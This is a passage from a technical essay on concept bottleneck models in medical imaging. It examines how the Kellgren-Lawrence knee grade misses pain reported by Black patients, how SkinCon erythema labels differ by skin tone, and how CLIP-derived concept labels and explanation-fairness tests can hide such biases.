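The calculation doesn't show where $D$ comes from. A better list can help if the cause is visible in the X-ray but missing from the list. If no X-ray shows the cause, as with stress at work, neither a longer list nor an ordinary neural network will recover it. To find out which case applies, researchers have to compare the listed signs with everything else in the image, as they have done for knees.

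### Where the knee grade came from

*Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis* (Kellgren and Lawrence, 1957) introduced the grade that the knee model predicts. *Classifications in Brief* (Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando, 2016) traces its history. Kellgren had studied rheumatism among coal miners in North West England and found that observers disagreed widely about its signs in X-rays of hands. He and Lawrence wanted to standardise such readings, so they proposed five grades and a set of reference X-rays. To test the scheme, two observers read 510 X-rays of eight kinds of joint from 85 people aged 55 to 64, chosen at random from an urban population. They agreed most on knees, with a correlation of 0.83, and least on wrists, at 0.10.

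This test showed that two people could grade knees in much the same way, but not that the grade captured everything wrong with a knee. Kohn and colleagues note that researchers know less about the second point. They cite a comparison of the grade with the cartilage damage surgeons saw through a small camera inside the joint. The correlation was only 0.30 or 0.42, depending on the angle of the X-ray.

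The Kellgren-Lawrence scale grades knee arthritis mainly by bone spurs. In one common version, grade 2 requires definite spurs and possible joint space narrowing, and grade 3 requires moderate spurs, definite narrowing and some sclerosis. The scale has no proper grade for a painful knee that has lost cartilage without growing spurs, and it does not cover arthritis behind the kneecap. Kellgren and Lawrence did not specify which signs belonged to which grade, so later researchers defined the grades differently. A review of studies from 1966 to 2006 found five different descriptions.

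Researchers who later used these knee X-rays to study pain describe the grade as a product of white British populations. Kohn and colleagues give no ethnic breakdown of the miners or the 85 people, though almost everyone in 1950s Britain was white. An influential 1987 American study of 1,424 elderly people also found that readers agreed well on the grade, but it had no Black, Hispanic or other non-European participants. This history is a reason to suspect that the grade misses signs that matter more in other groups, but it isn't evidence that such signs exist, because arthritis might look the same in everyone.

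The grade can affect treatment as well as research. According to Kohn and colleagues, some insurers won't approve a knee replacement until a doctor has documented the grade.

### The same X-rays, with pain as the outcome

In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Some researchers attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress. *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes how a team from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley tested whether the grade was instead missing something inside the knee.

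The team used the same knee X-rays as the first CBM study. Koh and colleagues had prepared their data using the procedure from an earlier version of the team's work, and the two studies share an author.

Patients answered questions about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening the leg. The answers give a score from 0 to 100, where lower numbers mean more pain. Among the 1,295 patients the team set aside for testing, Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average than other patients, nearly all of whom were white. Their knees were in severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for all patients.

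To see how much of this gap a measure of severity could account for, the team fitted a regression:

$$\text{pain score} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{Black} + \gamma \times \text{severity}.$$

The variable "Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, so the size of $\beta$ is the gap in pain between Black patients and other patients with the same measured severity. If differences in severity explained all of the difference in pain between the two groups, $\beta$ would be zero. The team ran the regression once with the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity and once with the output of a neural network that predicted pain from the X-ray alone.

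The network's training loss closely resembles that of a jointly trained CBM. For each X-ray, it was

$$(Y - \hat{Y})^2 + \lambda \sum_j \big(C^{(j)} - \hat{C}^{(j)}\big)^2,$$

where $Y$ is the pain score and the $C^{(j)}$ are the grade and the 18 other findings that radiologists had recorded. The network thus learned to predict the familiar signs, but its prediction of pain did not have to pass through them. It could use anything in the image.

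The table shows the gap in points before and after each adjustment, with the share explained in brackets.

| Patients compared | No adjustment | Adjusted for the grade | Adjusted for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9%) | 6.1 (43%) |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

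The estimates for race are fairly imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network, but the intervals are far apart.

With these figures, $D$ is about 9.7 points for a rule that predicts pain from the grade alone, so the rule must be wrong by at least 4.85 points on average for either Black patients or everyone else. If 16% of the people at each grade were Black, as in the test data overall, a rule fitted by least squares would underestimate Black patients' pain by about 8 points and overestimate other patients' pain by about 1.6. The error for Black patients would be about half the standard deviation of the pain scores, which was 16.2 points.

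The team also tested whether it mattered who was in the training data. They retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with five networks trained on equally large datasets from which they had removed other patients instead. The network trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while the other five explained 4.9 times as much on average. Some of what the grade misses must therefore be learnable from other patients' knees, but the network learned much more when its training data included Black patients.

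A measure that ranks knees differently could also change who gets surgery. The team simulated a rule under which a knee qualifies for replacement if the patient reports severe pain and the X-ray shows severe arthritis. When severe arthritis was defined as grade 3 or above, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. When the team used the network's score instead, and set the cut-off so that the same number of knees counted as severe overall, 22% qualified. The share of Black patients' knees that were in severe pain but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%.

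The simulation cannot show what surgeons would do, because the data do not include their reasoning or the results of operations chosen in this way. Formal guidelines require only some visible damage for surgery, but in practice patients with higher grades are more likely to have it. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022), a philosophical paper, uses the project as its case study because the team built the network specifically to remedy a health disparity.

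### Why a model of the grade would miss this

The knee CBM could pass every test described so far and give no hint of the problem. Its concepts are the signs that define the grade it predicts. Koh and colleagues recommend CBMs for medicine partly because its tasks are often "normatively defined with respect to a set of standard concepts". Write $G$ for the grade, $P$ for pain, $X$ for the X-ray and $C$ for the concepts. The evidence then suggests that

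$$I(G; X \mid C) \approx 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad I(P; X \mid C) > 0.$$

The concept set is close to complete for the grade and incomplete for pain.

Suppose a Black patient and a white patient both have X-rays that show slight narrowing and no spurs. The model gives them the same low grade for the same reasons. A radiologist checks the concept values and finds them all correct, so there is nothing to fix by intervention. Expert readers would have chosen the same grade, and the concepts' contributions add up to it exactly. Yet the Black patient's knee may hurt much more, for a reason that is visible in the X-ray but missing from the model's list of concepts. An audit by race would still show equal accuracy for the concepts and the grade, because it would check the model against the same signs the model uses to grade the knee.

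Applying the pain study to CBMs in this way is an inference. Koh and colleagues predicted the grade, not pain, and the pain team predicted pain without a concept bottleneck. Neither study shows how a CBM trained on pain scores would treat Black patients.

However, the pain team checked whether the network was only weighing signs that radiologists already record better than the grade does. They regressed pain on the network's prediction, then added the grade and the 18 findings. If these contained what the network had learned, the prediction's coefficient should have shrunk, but it went from 0.94 to 0.95. This suggests restoring the eight rare findings that Koh and colleagues dropped would not be enough to close the gap.

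Both studies entered zeros for findings that radiologists had not recorded, which weakens the check. Some of the network's advantage may come from ordinary signs in mild cases that nobody wrote down. If so, more thorough labelling would recover part of the signal without adding a new concept.

A CBM trained to predict pain might also avoid the $D/2$ bound through leakage, for example if its value for sclerosis contained extra information about pain. Black patients would then get better predictions, but the explanation would present hardened bone as the cause of pain that came from something else.

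### What the network may have learned

The network's predictions explain only 16% of the variance in pain scores ($R^2 = 0.16$), compared with 10% for the grade. It is therefore a poor guide to how much any one person's knee hurts. The team replies that the aim was to understand differences between groups, for which a low figure is normal. Their own numbers support this. With Black patients at 16% of the total, race by itself accounts for

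$$\frac{0.16 \times 0.84 \times 10.6^2}{16.2^2} \approx 0.06,$$

or 6% of the variance, even though the gap between the groups is large. But surgeons treat individuals, so the reply is less persuasive when it comes to deciding who should have an operation.

The network may also have partly learned to recognise race, which is harder to rule out. Its predictions would then stand in for race in the regression, and adjusting for them would shrink the gap without revealing anything about knees. After the team controlled for race, income and education, the predictions were still strongly related to pain, with the coefficient falling only from 0.94 to 0.83. This shows that the network had learned something besides race, but not how much of the 43% came from each source.

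The retraining experiment is more informative on this point. A network trained without Black patients could not have learned that they report more pain, yet it still explained about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. However, it could have learned to detect signs of poverty, which is more common among the Black patients in the data.

The network could also have exploited differences between clinical centres. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024) reports that a network of the same type, trained on the same collection of knee X-rays, could identify an X-ray's clinical centre with over 95% accuracy. The pain team had anticipated this problem, so they trained the network on four of the five centres, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each centre. On average, the network explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. Recognising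 a centre doesn't help if the training data didn't include it, so such shortcuts can't account for most of the result.

The researchers could not identify the features behind the predictions. They made a heat map by covering one small region of an X-ray at a time and recording how much the prediction changed. In their example, the most influential regions were in and around the joint space. A radiologist would look there too, so the map doesn't show what the radiologist is missing.

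Damage to soft tissue is one candidate explanation for the racial gap, but the pain team's results count against it. Cartilage and the menisci, the pads that cushion the joint, are not directly visible on an X-ray, but *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference of MRI-defined cartilage* (2026) presents a network that infers damage to them from ordinary X-rays. Such damage can exist in knees with a grade of 0 or 1. For 22% of the observations, the pain team also had MRI scores covering cartilage, menisci and bone marrow. Adjusting for these scores explained just 2% of the racial gap in that subset, while the team's network explained 52%. The team had condensed the MRI scores into ten yes-or-no variables, which may have lost some relevant detail.

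Familiar signs may also be more useful for predicting pain than doctors assume. In *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity* (2024), a machine-learning model that used scored X-ray features assessed pain slightly better than one that used more detailed MRI scores. A CBM that predicts pain from a list of named signs may therefore work, but the study doesn't show whether such a model would reduce the racial gap.

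More than half of the gap, 6.1 points out of 10.6, remained after the team adjusted for the network's predictions. Leskovec nevertheless told Stanford HAI that "the pain is in the knee", arguing that a network could not have captured the pain from X-rays if it came from anywhere else. The published study attributes only "much of" the pain to factors within the knee. Even that claim depends on how one interprets a correlation. For example, a knee X-ray probably contains information about a patient's weight, which is related to pain. Controlling for weight, age, past injuries, smoking and several other factors lowered the network's coefficient from 0.94 to 0.77, so these factors explain some, but not most, of its success.

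Causes outside the knee could therefore still explain the rest of the gap. A note from UNC School of Medicine mentions stress from systemic racism, which can add to pain in general. No concept set for X-rays could include this stress, and a hospital that relied only on better image analysis would leave it untreated.

### Evidence from other patients

All the pain team's results come from one collection of X-rays with only about 700 Black patients, and the team called for tests in independent populations. *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer collection that would allow a much larger test. It contains 503,261 knee X-rays of 83,011 patients, 40% of them Black, from four hospitals affiliated with Emory University in Atlanta. On a scale from 0 to 10, Black patients reported an average knee pain of 4.7 and white patients 3.6, although the Black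 patients were over four years younger on average.

These data were measured less carefully than those of the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Hospital staff recorded the pain scores during routine care, sometimes giving the location only as "leg". A neural network assigned the Kellgren-Lawrence grades, and Price and colleagues did not check them systematically. On a different collection, this network had agreed with the recorded grade for 76% of knees. A test of the pain network would have to allow for errors in these grades, because a badly measured grade explains less of any gap than an accurate one would.

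*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm to sort 20,030 people in the Emory data, all with knee arthritis and a recorded pain score, into three clusters by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. One cluster consisted of older patients with severe damage, and another of younger patients with mild damage and frequent injuries. The typical pain score in both was about 4. The third cluster had a typical score of 8, although its average grade was lower than that of the older patients (2.5 against 2.9).

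Black patients made up 54% of this "pain-dominant" cluster and about 30% of each of the others. Half of the Black patients belonged to it, compared with a quarter of the white patients. Patients in this cluster were also slower to receive a knee replacement than those in the older cluster, even after Alkhatatbeh and colleagues adjusted for grade, pain, age, sex and race.

This confirms in a separate population that many Black patients have more pain than their grade suggests. But the analysis used only the grade from the X-rays, so it can't show whether the extra pain comes from something in the knee that radiologists overlook or from a cause outside the knee. Only testing the pain network, or one like it, on the Emory X-rays could do that.

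### A signal without a name

With the knee CBM, a doctor can tell a patient exactly why her knee received a low grade, but those reasons leave out whatever the grade misses about her pain. If the doctor uses the pain network instead, he can tell her that her X-ray resembles those of people in severe pain, but not which features they share or whether an operation would remove those features.

The pain team's network detected a signal that the radiologists' list had missed, but the team could not name it. They suggested showing the network's score and heat map to a doctor, who would make the decision. Koh and colleagues suggest a side channel for cases where the list of concepts is incomplete. Either approach would let the extra signal affect a Black patient's treatment, but the part of the explanation that mattered most to her would have no name. A concept bottleneck model can name it only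 after someone has worked out what the network detects and radiologists have labelled it in enough X-rays, including those of Black patients.

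## How concept labels come to differ between groups

Once a sign is on the list of concepts, annotators must record whether it is present in each of thousands of training images. If they miss it more often in one group, the concept predictor will learn to miss it more often in that group too, even if the concept is well chosen.

The simplest example is the majority vote on the bird photographs, which labels a brown female of a mostly black species as black. In the test of interventions, the program that stood in for an expert also used the majority values, so "correcting" the female's wing colour replaced a true brown with a false black. This would tend to improve the model's answer, because the label predictor had learned to associate that species with black wings. A birdwatcher who entered the true colour might make the answer worse. Koh and colleagues set the concepts for hidden parts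 of a bird to zero, but they made no similar allowance for sex or age.

Labelling each image separately avoids this error, but others can still occur. Furby and colleagues also trained models on CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 chest X-rays. Software had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports. Furby and colleagues recorded a finding, such as a fracture, as absent if it had no label and as present if its label was "uncertain". Labels like these depend on what a radiologist chose to write down, so a group with less thorough reports will seem to have fewer findings.

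### One dermatologist and 48 concepts

Dermatologists have an established vocabulary for describing skin, so their field is well suited to CBMs. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) turned that vocabulary into a dataset. Two dermatologists chose 48 concepts, such as "plaque" (a raised area more than a centimetre wide), "scale" and "erythema" (the reddening of inflamed skin). A single dermatologist then marked which concepts were present in each photograph. The dataset has 3,230 photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection taken from two online atlases, and 656 from a smaller collection, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI).

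In one of two checks on the labels, Daneshjou and colleagues had another dermatologist review 323 images, and this reviewer agreed with 97.6% of the marks. But the reviewer saw only the concepts that the first dermatologist had marked, so the check could detect false marks but not missing ones.

For the second check, two more dermatologists labelled 956 images from scratch. They agreed with the original labels 92% of the time on the Fitzpatrick17k images. This sounds high, but few of the 48 concepts apply to any one image. *DermKG* (2026), which builds a diagnostic system on the same labels, gives an average of 3.11. If the 92% counts all 48 labels for every image, then somebody who marked nothing at all would agree with the original labels even more often:

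$$1 - \frac{3.11}{48} \approx 93.5\%.$$

The overall figure therefore reveals little about any single concept, let alone about one concept on dark skin.

*Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) converts the annotations in several other collections to SkinCon's 48 concepts, using a language model where experts had written free text. The resulting dataset is five times as large as SkinCon. If an expert wrote "violaceous plaque" (a purplish plaque), the language model's output may determine whether that counts as erythema.

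### Less redness, more pigment

Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, audited SkinCon for differences by skin tone. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun, and counted types I and II as light and types V and VI as dark. After they removed near-duplicates, 2,217 of the 3,230 photographs remained, including 1,176 of light skin and 242 of dark skin.

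A simple comparison of the two groups could mislead, because the photographs of dark skin may show different diseases. Li and colleagues therefore compared images of the same disease. Let $C_{ik}$ be 1 if the dermatologist marked concept $k$ on image $i$, and let $D_i$ be 1 for dark skin and 0 for light skin. They fitted

$$\log \frac{P(C_{ik}=1)}{1-P(C_{ik}=1)} = \alpha_{k,d(i)} + \beta_k D_i,$$

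where $\alpha_{k,d(i)}$ gives each disease its own starting level. The fraction on the left is the odds that the dermatologist marked the concept. The quantity $e^{\beta_k}$ is the odds ratio, the factor by which these odds change between light and dark skin within a disease. A value of 1 means no difference. The fit used only diseases with at least ten images, both skin tones, and some images with the mark and some without.

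| Concept | Odds ratio, SkinCon labels | Same, with a second set of skin-type labels | Odds ratio, model's yes-or-no predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erythema | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Hyperpigmentation (darkened skin) | 6.19 | 9.93 | 8.94 |
| Hypopigmentation (lightened skin) | 4.50 | 6.28 | 4.37 |

The 95% interval for erythema is 0.08 to 0.23. Li and colleagues used papules (small bumps) and scale as controls, since these don't depend on colour, and found no clear difference for either. So the dermatologist doesn't seem to have labelled dark skin less thoroughly in general.

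An odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages. Suppose the dermatologist marked erythema in 60% of the light-skin images of some disease. The odds are $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.17 gives odds of 0.255 on dark skin, which is a rate of $0.255/1.255$, or about 20%. For hyperpigmentation, a rate of 20% on light skin would imply about 61% on dark skin. A model trained on these labels would learn that the same disease usually appears red on light skin and hyperpigmented on dark skin.

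Li and colleagues trained an evidential concept embedding model, which also estimates how much evidence it has for each concept. They never gave it the patients' skin types, and they tested it on images it hadn't seen in training. For erythema, its predicted probabilities had an odds ratio of 0.25 for dark skin compared with light skin, so a rate of 60% on light skin would correspond to about 27% on dark skin. After they converted the probabilities to yes or no, the difference between skin types was about as strong as in the labels, or stronger. The model must have picked up this difference from the photographs, possibly from skin colour itself.

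### Why error detectors missed it

Li and colleagues tested three methods for finding wrong labels in a dataset. *Confident learning* trains a model without the image in question, then scores the recorded label by the probability the model gives it. If the model gives erythema a probability of $p$ and the label is "absent", the score is $1-p$, and a low score makes the label suspect. The second method measures how strongly the model's predictions favoured the recorded label during training. The third treats a label as suspect if the model has little evidence about the concept.

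They compared SkinCon's labels with SkinCAP, a collection of dermatologist-checked captions for the same photographs. They counted an image as a potential omission if it had no erythema mark in SkinCon but its caption mentioned redness or used the word "violaceous". They found 188 potential omissions among 643 images.

They also built a baseline that did not use the image. It scored each case by how often SkinCon's dermatologist had marked erythema for that disease, so a missing mark was most suspicious for a disease that was usually red. The table shows how well each method ranked the potential omissions above the other images, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance).

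| Images without an erythema mark | Potential omissions | Disease only | Confident learning | Training history | Model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 188 of 643 | 0.723 | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.483 |
| Dark skin | 37 of 121 | 0.618 | 0.474 | 0.517 | 0.455 |
| Light skin | 83 of 273 | 0.760 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.486 |

All three detectors did worse than the baseline, and the uncertainty score was no better than chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the omissions too. Suppose the model predicts erythema at the rates in the example, 0.6 on light skin and 0.2 on dark skin. If the dermatologist overlooked redness on dark skin, the recorded "absent" gets a score of 0.8 and looks correct. The same mistake on light skin gets 0.4. A correct "present" on dark skin gets only 0.2, so it looks the most likely to be wrong.

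The actual flags followed this pattern. Confident learning flagged "present" labels for erythema about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, but flagged "absent" labels only about half as often. Changing the labels accordingly would widen the difference between the groups. The total number of flags wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two trends partly cancel out. Li and colleagues ranked 22 concepts by how much more often the method flagged them on dark skin, and erythema came between sixth and eleventh, depending on the training run.

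Interventions rely on a clinician to notice that a predicted concept is wrong, but a clinician who has only the photograph may miss faint redness for the same reason as the dermatologist who labelled it.

### Missed redness or a real difference

The audit shows that the labels differ by skin tone, but not which labels are wrong. Li and colleagues used the captions to test whether the dermatologist had overlooked more erythema on dark skin. If so, among images the dermatologist had not marked for erythema, captions should mention redness more often for dark skin. They could not confirm this. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.81, based on only 109 images. The people who checked the captions had also seen only the photographs, so they may have missed the same redness.

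The raw counts fit this result, since captions mention redness for 31% of the unmarked dark-skin images and 30% of the unmarked light-skin ones. But a larger share of the dark-skin images is unmarked, so redness mentioned in the captions is missing from the labels about twice as often for dark skin. These potential omissions make up 15% of all the dark-skin images in the audit (37 images) and 7% of the light-skin ones (83 images). This comparison doesn't account for differences in disease, so it is only suggestive.

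The pigment results may partly reflect real differences. Inflammation leaves dark marks more often on darker skin, so a dermatologist who records them more often there may be right. Images of the same disease can also differ in stage, treatment or lighting. The result held with a second set of skin-type labels, but both sets could share an error, for example if dark patches led people to judge the surrounding skin as darker than it was.

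The dermatologists who wrote the captions also proposed diagnoses, and may have mentioned redness because they expected it in that disease. This would bias the comparison in favour of the baseline, which is given only the disease. Another limitation is that all the results about models and detectors come from a single concept model.

Li and colleagues call the DDI dataset the obvious next test. It has 207 images of the two darkest skin types, nearly as many as the 242 in the audit, and SkinCon already provides labels for the same 48 concepts. Biopsies confirmed every diagnosis in DDI, so comparisons within each disease would be more reliable.

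### What erythema looks like on dark skin

Clinical practice gives the strongest reason to suspect missed redness. In *Reviewing how we describe skin symptoms* (2020), the British Association of Dermatologists traces the usual vocabulary to 18th-century Western Europe and calls it biased towards lighter skin. Its examples are "erythematous" and "salmon-coloured", and SkinCon's list includes both "Erythema" and "Salmon". The association defines erythema as a change in skin colour caused by increased blood flow in certain capillaries, and considers it misleading to call this simply redness. Doctors want to know about the blood flow, and redness is a sign of it that works best on pale skin.

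Erythema may look violaceous, grey or brown on dark skin, according to *Diagnostic Disparities in Erythema Visibility* (Forsyth, Prajapati and colleagues, 2025). Psoriasis typically forms red plaques on light skin but violaceous-brown ones on dark skin, where the scale may be more noticeable than the colour. SkinCon's list includes "Purple" and "Gray", but the dermatologist used them for only 85 and 5 of the Fitzpatrick17k images, respectively. Even if a labeller used them carefully, a CBM would treat the same inflammation as a different concept depending on the patient's skin colour.

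Dermatologists also get less practice with dark skin. Forsyth and colleagues cite a study of textbooks in which only 20.1% of the images showed skin types IV to VI. They also cite a study in which participants diagnosed 72.1% of cases correctly on lighter skin and 52.8% on darker skin. Yet experience may not be enough. According to the review *Phenotypes, endotypes and genotypes of atopic dermatitis and allergy*, scores based on erythema greatly underestimate the severity of eczema on dark skin, even when the dermatologists mostly treat patients with dark skin. Hiring such specialists to label photographs might therefore help less than expected.

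Forsyth and colleagues cite a study that found Black children were nearly six times as likely as white children to have severe eczema, after adjusting for how red the children's skin looked to the examiner. Without the adjustment, the two groups seemed about equally ill. Among children with the same recorded redness (erythema), then, the Black children tended to be much sicker. A CBM that received "mild erythema" for two such children could not tell them apart by that concept.

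Instruments might avoid the problem of visibility, though pigment can cause problems for them too. In *Quantifying Erythema and Skin Tone Variation in Cutaneous Rashes*, Aoki, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined 44 patients with rashes using a device that estimates blood and pigment from reflected light. They report higher erythema readings in people with darker skin and suggest the device detects inflammation that the eye misses. However, readings on healthy skin also rose with pigment (a correlation of 0.52), so pigment itself may have raised the readings on rashes. Only one patient had the darkest skin type. Forsyth and colleagues also discuss ultrasound, which measures skin thickness and so doesn't depend on skin colour.

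A doctor examining a patient in person has simpler options. *Art of prevention* recommends lighting the skin from the side, feeling it for bumps and hardness, comparing it with unaffected areas, and asking whether the itching disturbs the patient's sleep. Most of these are impossible with a single photograph. Concept labels from in-person examinations could therefore include signs that labels from images leave out, although a model would still need some visible trace of a sign to predict it.

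Li and colleagues recommend that instructions for labellers describe each colour sign as it looks on dark skin, where erythema is often violaceous or dusky. They also want researchers to report the odds ratio between skin tones within each disease for every concept, compare any error detector with the disease-only baseline, and have suspected errors reviewed independently. Calculating the odds ratios requires no new labels if the dataset records diagnosis and skin tone, and it would have revealed the pattern in SkinCon at the start.

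### How annotators affect skin-tone labels

This kind of audit requires someone to judge each patient's skin tone. In Fitzpatrick17k, annotators who were not dermatologists judged it from the photographs. Their judgements may vary with their background, as judgements about faces in CelebA seem to.

In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) first asked five professional photographers in India and five in the United States to label photographs of 19 people on a scale of ten skin tones. For one person, the photographers in India mostly chose tones 3 to 5, and those in the United States 5 to 7. But the two groups differed significantly on only three images, and one or two such differences could arise by chance across so many images.

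In their much larger main study, Schumann and colleagues asked trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana to label each image, with five people per region. Annotators from the same region agreed closely (a correlation of 0.86 to 0.94 for images of the same person), but the regions differed systematically from one another. The differences also appeared in a second test with 86,809 faces from ordinary photographs. Checking whether annotators agree, the usual test of label quality, can therefore miss a bias shared by people from one region.

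The differences were modest. For 18 of the 19 people, the median judgement was within one step of the value chosen by the sociologist who designed the scale. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least ten annotators per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. They also suggest recruiting annotators from the region where people will use the model, but note that this needs more study. One person labelled the concepts in each SkinCon image, so nobody can separate that person's labelling habits from the appearance of the skin.

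*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether annotators' own skin tone affected how they judged the skin tone of others. The 165 US-based participants rated portraits and photographs of skin diseases from Fitzpatrick17k. They rated skin as slightly closer to their own, but the effect was not statistically significant. Because 78% of the participants were white and few had dark skin, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

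The design of the task had a clearer effect. Participants agreed less about the photographs of skin diseases than about the portraits, perhaps because a face provides clues to a person's ethnicity. They were also generally more certain of their answers when the scale ran from dark to light instead of the usual light to dark. The lower agreement is relevant to SkinCon because its photographs also show skin diseases. Random errors in skin type would put some photographs in the wrong group, which tends to make differences in the concept labels between the two groups look smaller than they are. Systematic errors could make an audit understate or overstate those differences.

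Both studies concern skin tone, which only a few concept sets include. They suggest how people might label other visual concepts, but they don't show that dermatologists' nationality or skin colour affects how often they mark erythema.

### Labels from an image-text model

Label-free CBMs replace the human labeller with CLIP, which has one network $E_I$ that turns an image into a list of numbers and another, $E_T$, that does the same for a phrase. The concept label for image $x$ and phrase $t$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

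$$s(x,t) = \frac{E_I(x) \cdot E_T(t)}{\lVert E_I(x) \rVert \, \lVert E_T(t) \rVert}.$$

The score is higher when the image more closely resembles images that carried similar text in CLIP's training data, but it doesn't record whether the concept is present. Furby and colleagues mention a label-free CBM that assigned the concept "long tail with white stripes" to a picture of a bird whose tail was hidden. As with the majority vote, the bird received a feature typical of similar birds.

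A score based on resemblance will be lower for an object that looks unlike the usual pictures of its kind. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) tested this with Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in homes at different income levels. CLIP's scores for the object's correct name generally rose with household income. As a hypothetical example, suppose "stove" scores 0.30 on average for stoves in rich homes and 0.24 for stoves in poor homes. A concept predictor trained on these scores would learn to score "stove" lower in pictures from poor homes, even though every picture contains a stove. This could happen without any data on household income, just as the dermatology model was not given the patients' skin types.

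Rewording a concept can reduce this gap. *Culture Affordance Atlas* replaced the names of objects with descriptions of what people use them for, so the text for a stove would describe cooking food. The differences between income levels shrank, and they almost disappeared when the descriptions combined name and function. The British dermatologists' definition of erythema makes a similar change by describing blood flow instead of the usual appearance. That definition might not help CLIP much, however, because CLIP can only use what a photograph shows.

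Developers also use CLIP's scores to choose training data, keeping the image-caption pairs that match best. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on data filtered this way with models trained on unfiltered English data, in five configurations. The table gives the range of the change in error rate, in percentage points.

| Test images | Change in error with CLIP filtering |
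|---|---|
| Standard Western benchmarks | 0.9 to 3.4 lower |
| Dollar Street | 1.5 to 6.2 higher |
| GeoDE (objects from different world regions) | 2.1 to 6.1 higher |

Filtering thus improved results on the tests researchers use most but worsened them on geographically diverse ones. A filter not based on CLIP had similar effects, so the problem isn't limited to CLIP. Label-free CBMs are exposed to it at two stages, because they use CLIP both to discard concepts that match few images and to label the ones that remain.

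Some evidence also favours CLIP. In a small test in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025), a multilingual version of CLIP gave higher scores to captions that named a culturally specific item, such as paella or a cheongsam (a Chinese dress), than to generic captions. However, these items are famous and the test was qualitative. *CultureCLIP* (2025), which adapts CLIP to cultural concepts, uses more formal tests in which the model must choose the right description of a picture from two or four options.

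Even a perfect result on such tests would not be enough to validate concept labels, because the tests compare several phrases for one picture, while a concept predictor learns from the scores of one phrase across many pictures. CLIP could rank "stove" above every alternative in each home and still give it lower scores in poor homes. To detect this, a developer would need to compare scores on pictures from each group in which people had confirmed that the concept was present.

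## How biased concepts become unfair explanations

A concept predictor that has learned to underestimate erythema on dark skin passes this error on to the explanation. Two patients with equally inflamed skin may then get different explanations, even though each explanation describes the model's computation exactly. Whether this is unfair depends on which patients an auditor treats as alike.

### A test for equal reasons

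Popoola and Sheppard require explanations to be independent of group membership among people with the same relevant features. In full, for any two groups $a$ and $b$, any combination $r$ of relevant features and any set $S$ of possible explanations,

$$P(E \in S \mid R = r, A = a) = P(E \in S \mid R = r, A = b).$$

An auditor sorts people into cells that share the same relevant features, then compares the groups within each cell. A model always gives the same explanation for the same input, but people in a cell can still differ in other ways, so their explanations can differ too. Popoola and Sheppard count every feature as relevant except the protected attribute and its proxies, which are features that can stand in for it, as a postcode can for race.

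They add five axioms for a fair explanation system:

- *Process consistency*: similar people in different groups get similar explanations.
- *Counterfactual stability*: a person's explanation would stay the same if only their group membership changed.
- *Distributional parity*: the overall mix of explanations is about the same in every group.
- *Actionability symmetry*: acting on an explanation to get a better decision costs about the same in every group.
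- *Epistemic accessibility*: people in every group are equally able to understand an explanation, contest it and act on it.

Popoola and Sheppard rate CBMs and simple scorecards as able to satisfy the first four axioms by design and the fifth, epistemic accessibility, only partly. They rate post-hoc methods lower on all five. These ratings are judgements rather than experimental results. In the same survey, they warn that the choice of concepts "encodes cultural and social assumptions that may disadvantage certain groups", but they don't test this on a CBM.

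The rating for counterfactual stability looks too generous for models that use photographs. If an auditor changes only the race in a patient's record, a model that doesn't use the record will pass trivially. A serious test would need a realistic picture of the same rash on a different skin tone, and whoever made the picture would have to know how the disease looks on that skin. Actionability symmetry doesn't fit medicine well. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that acting on an explanation may be biologically impossible, since patients can't remove their own bone spurs to get a lower grade.

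### Which features count as relevant

The result of the test depends on what goes into $R$. If $R$ contains the model's own concept values, $\hat{c}$, then $E \perp A \mid \hat{c}$ holds automatically, because a CBM gives everyone with the same concept values the same explanation. Passing this version of the test is no evidence of fairness, since a model that judged job applicants by "Attractive" and "Big Nose" would pass, and so would one whose concept predictor returned random numbers.

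Suppose instead that $R$ contains the signs a patient really has, $C$. The test then requires the concept predictor to make each error equally often in every group, at least for concepts with nonzero weight. A model that misses erythema more often on dark skin fails the test. This is the version that matters to patients, but the auditor must know $C$ to apply it, and a dataset contains only the concept labels.

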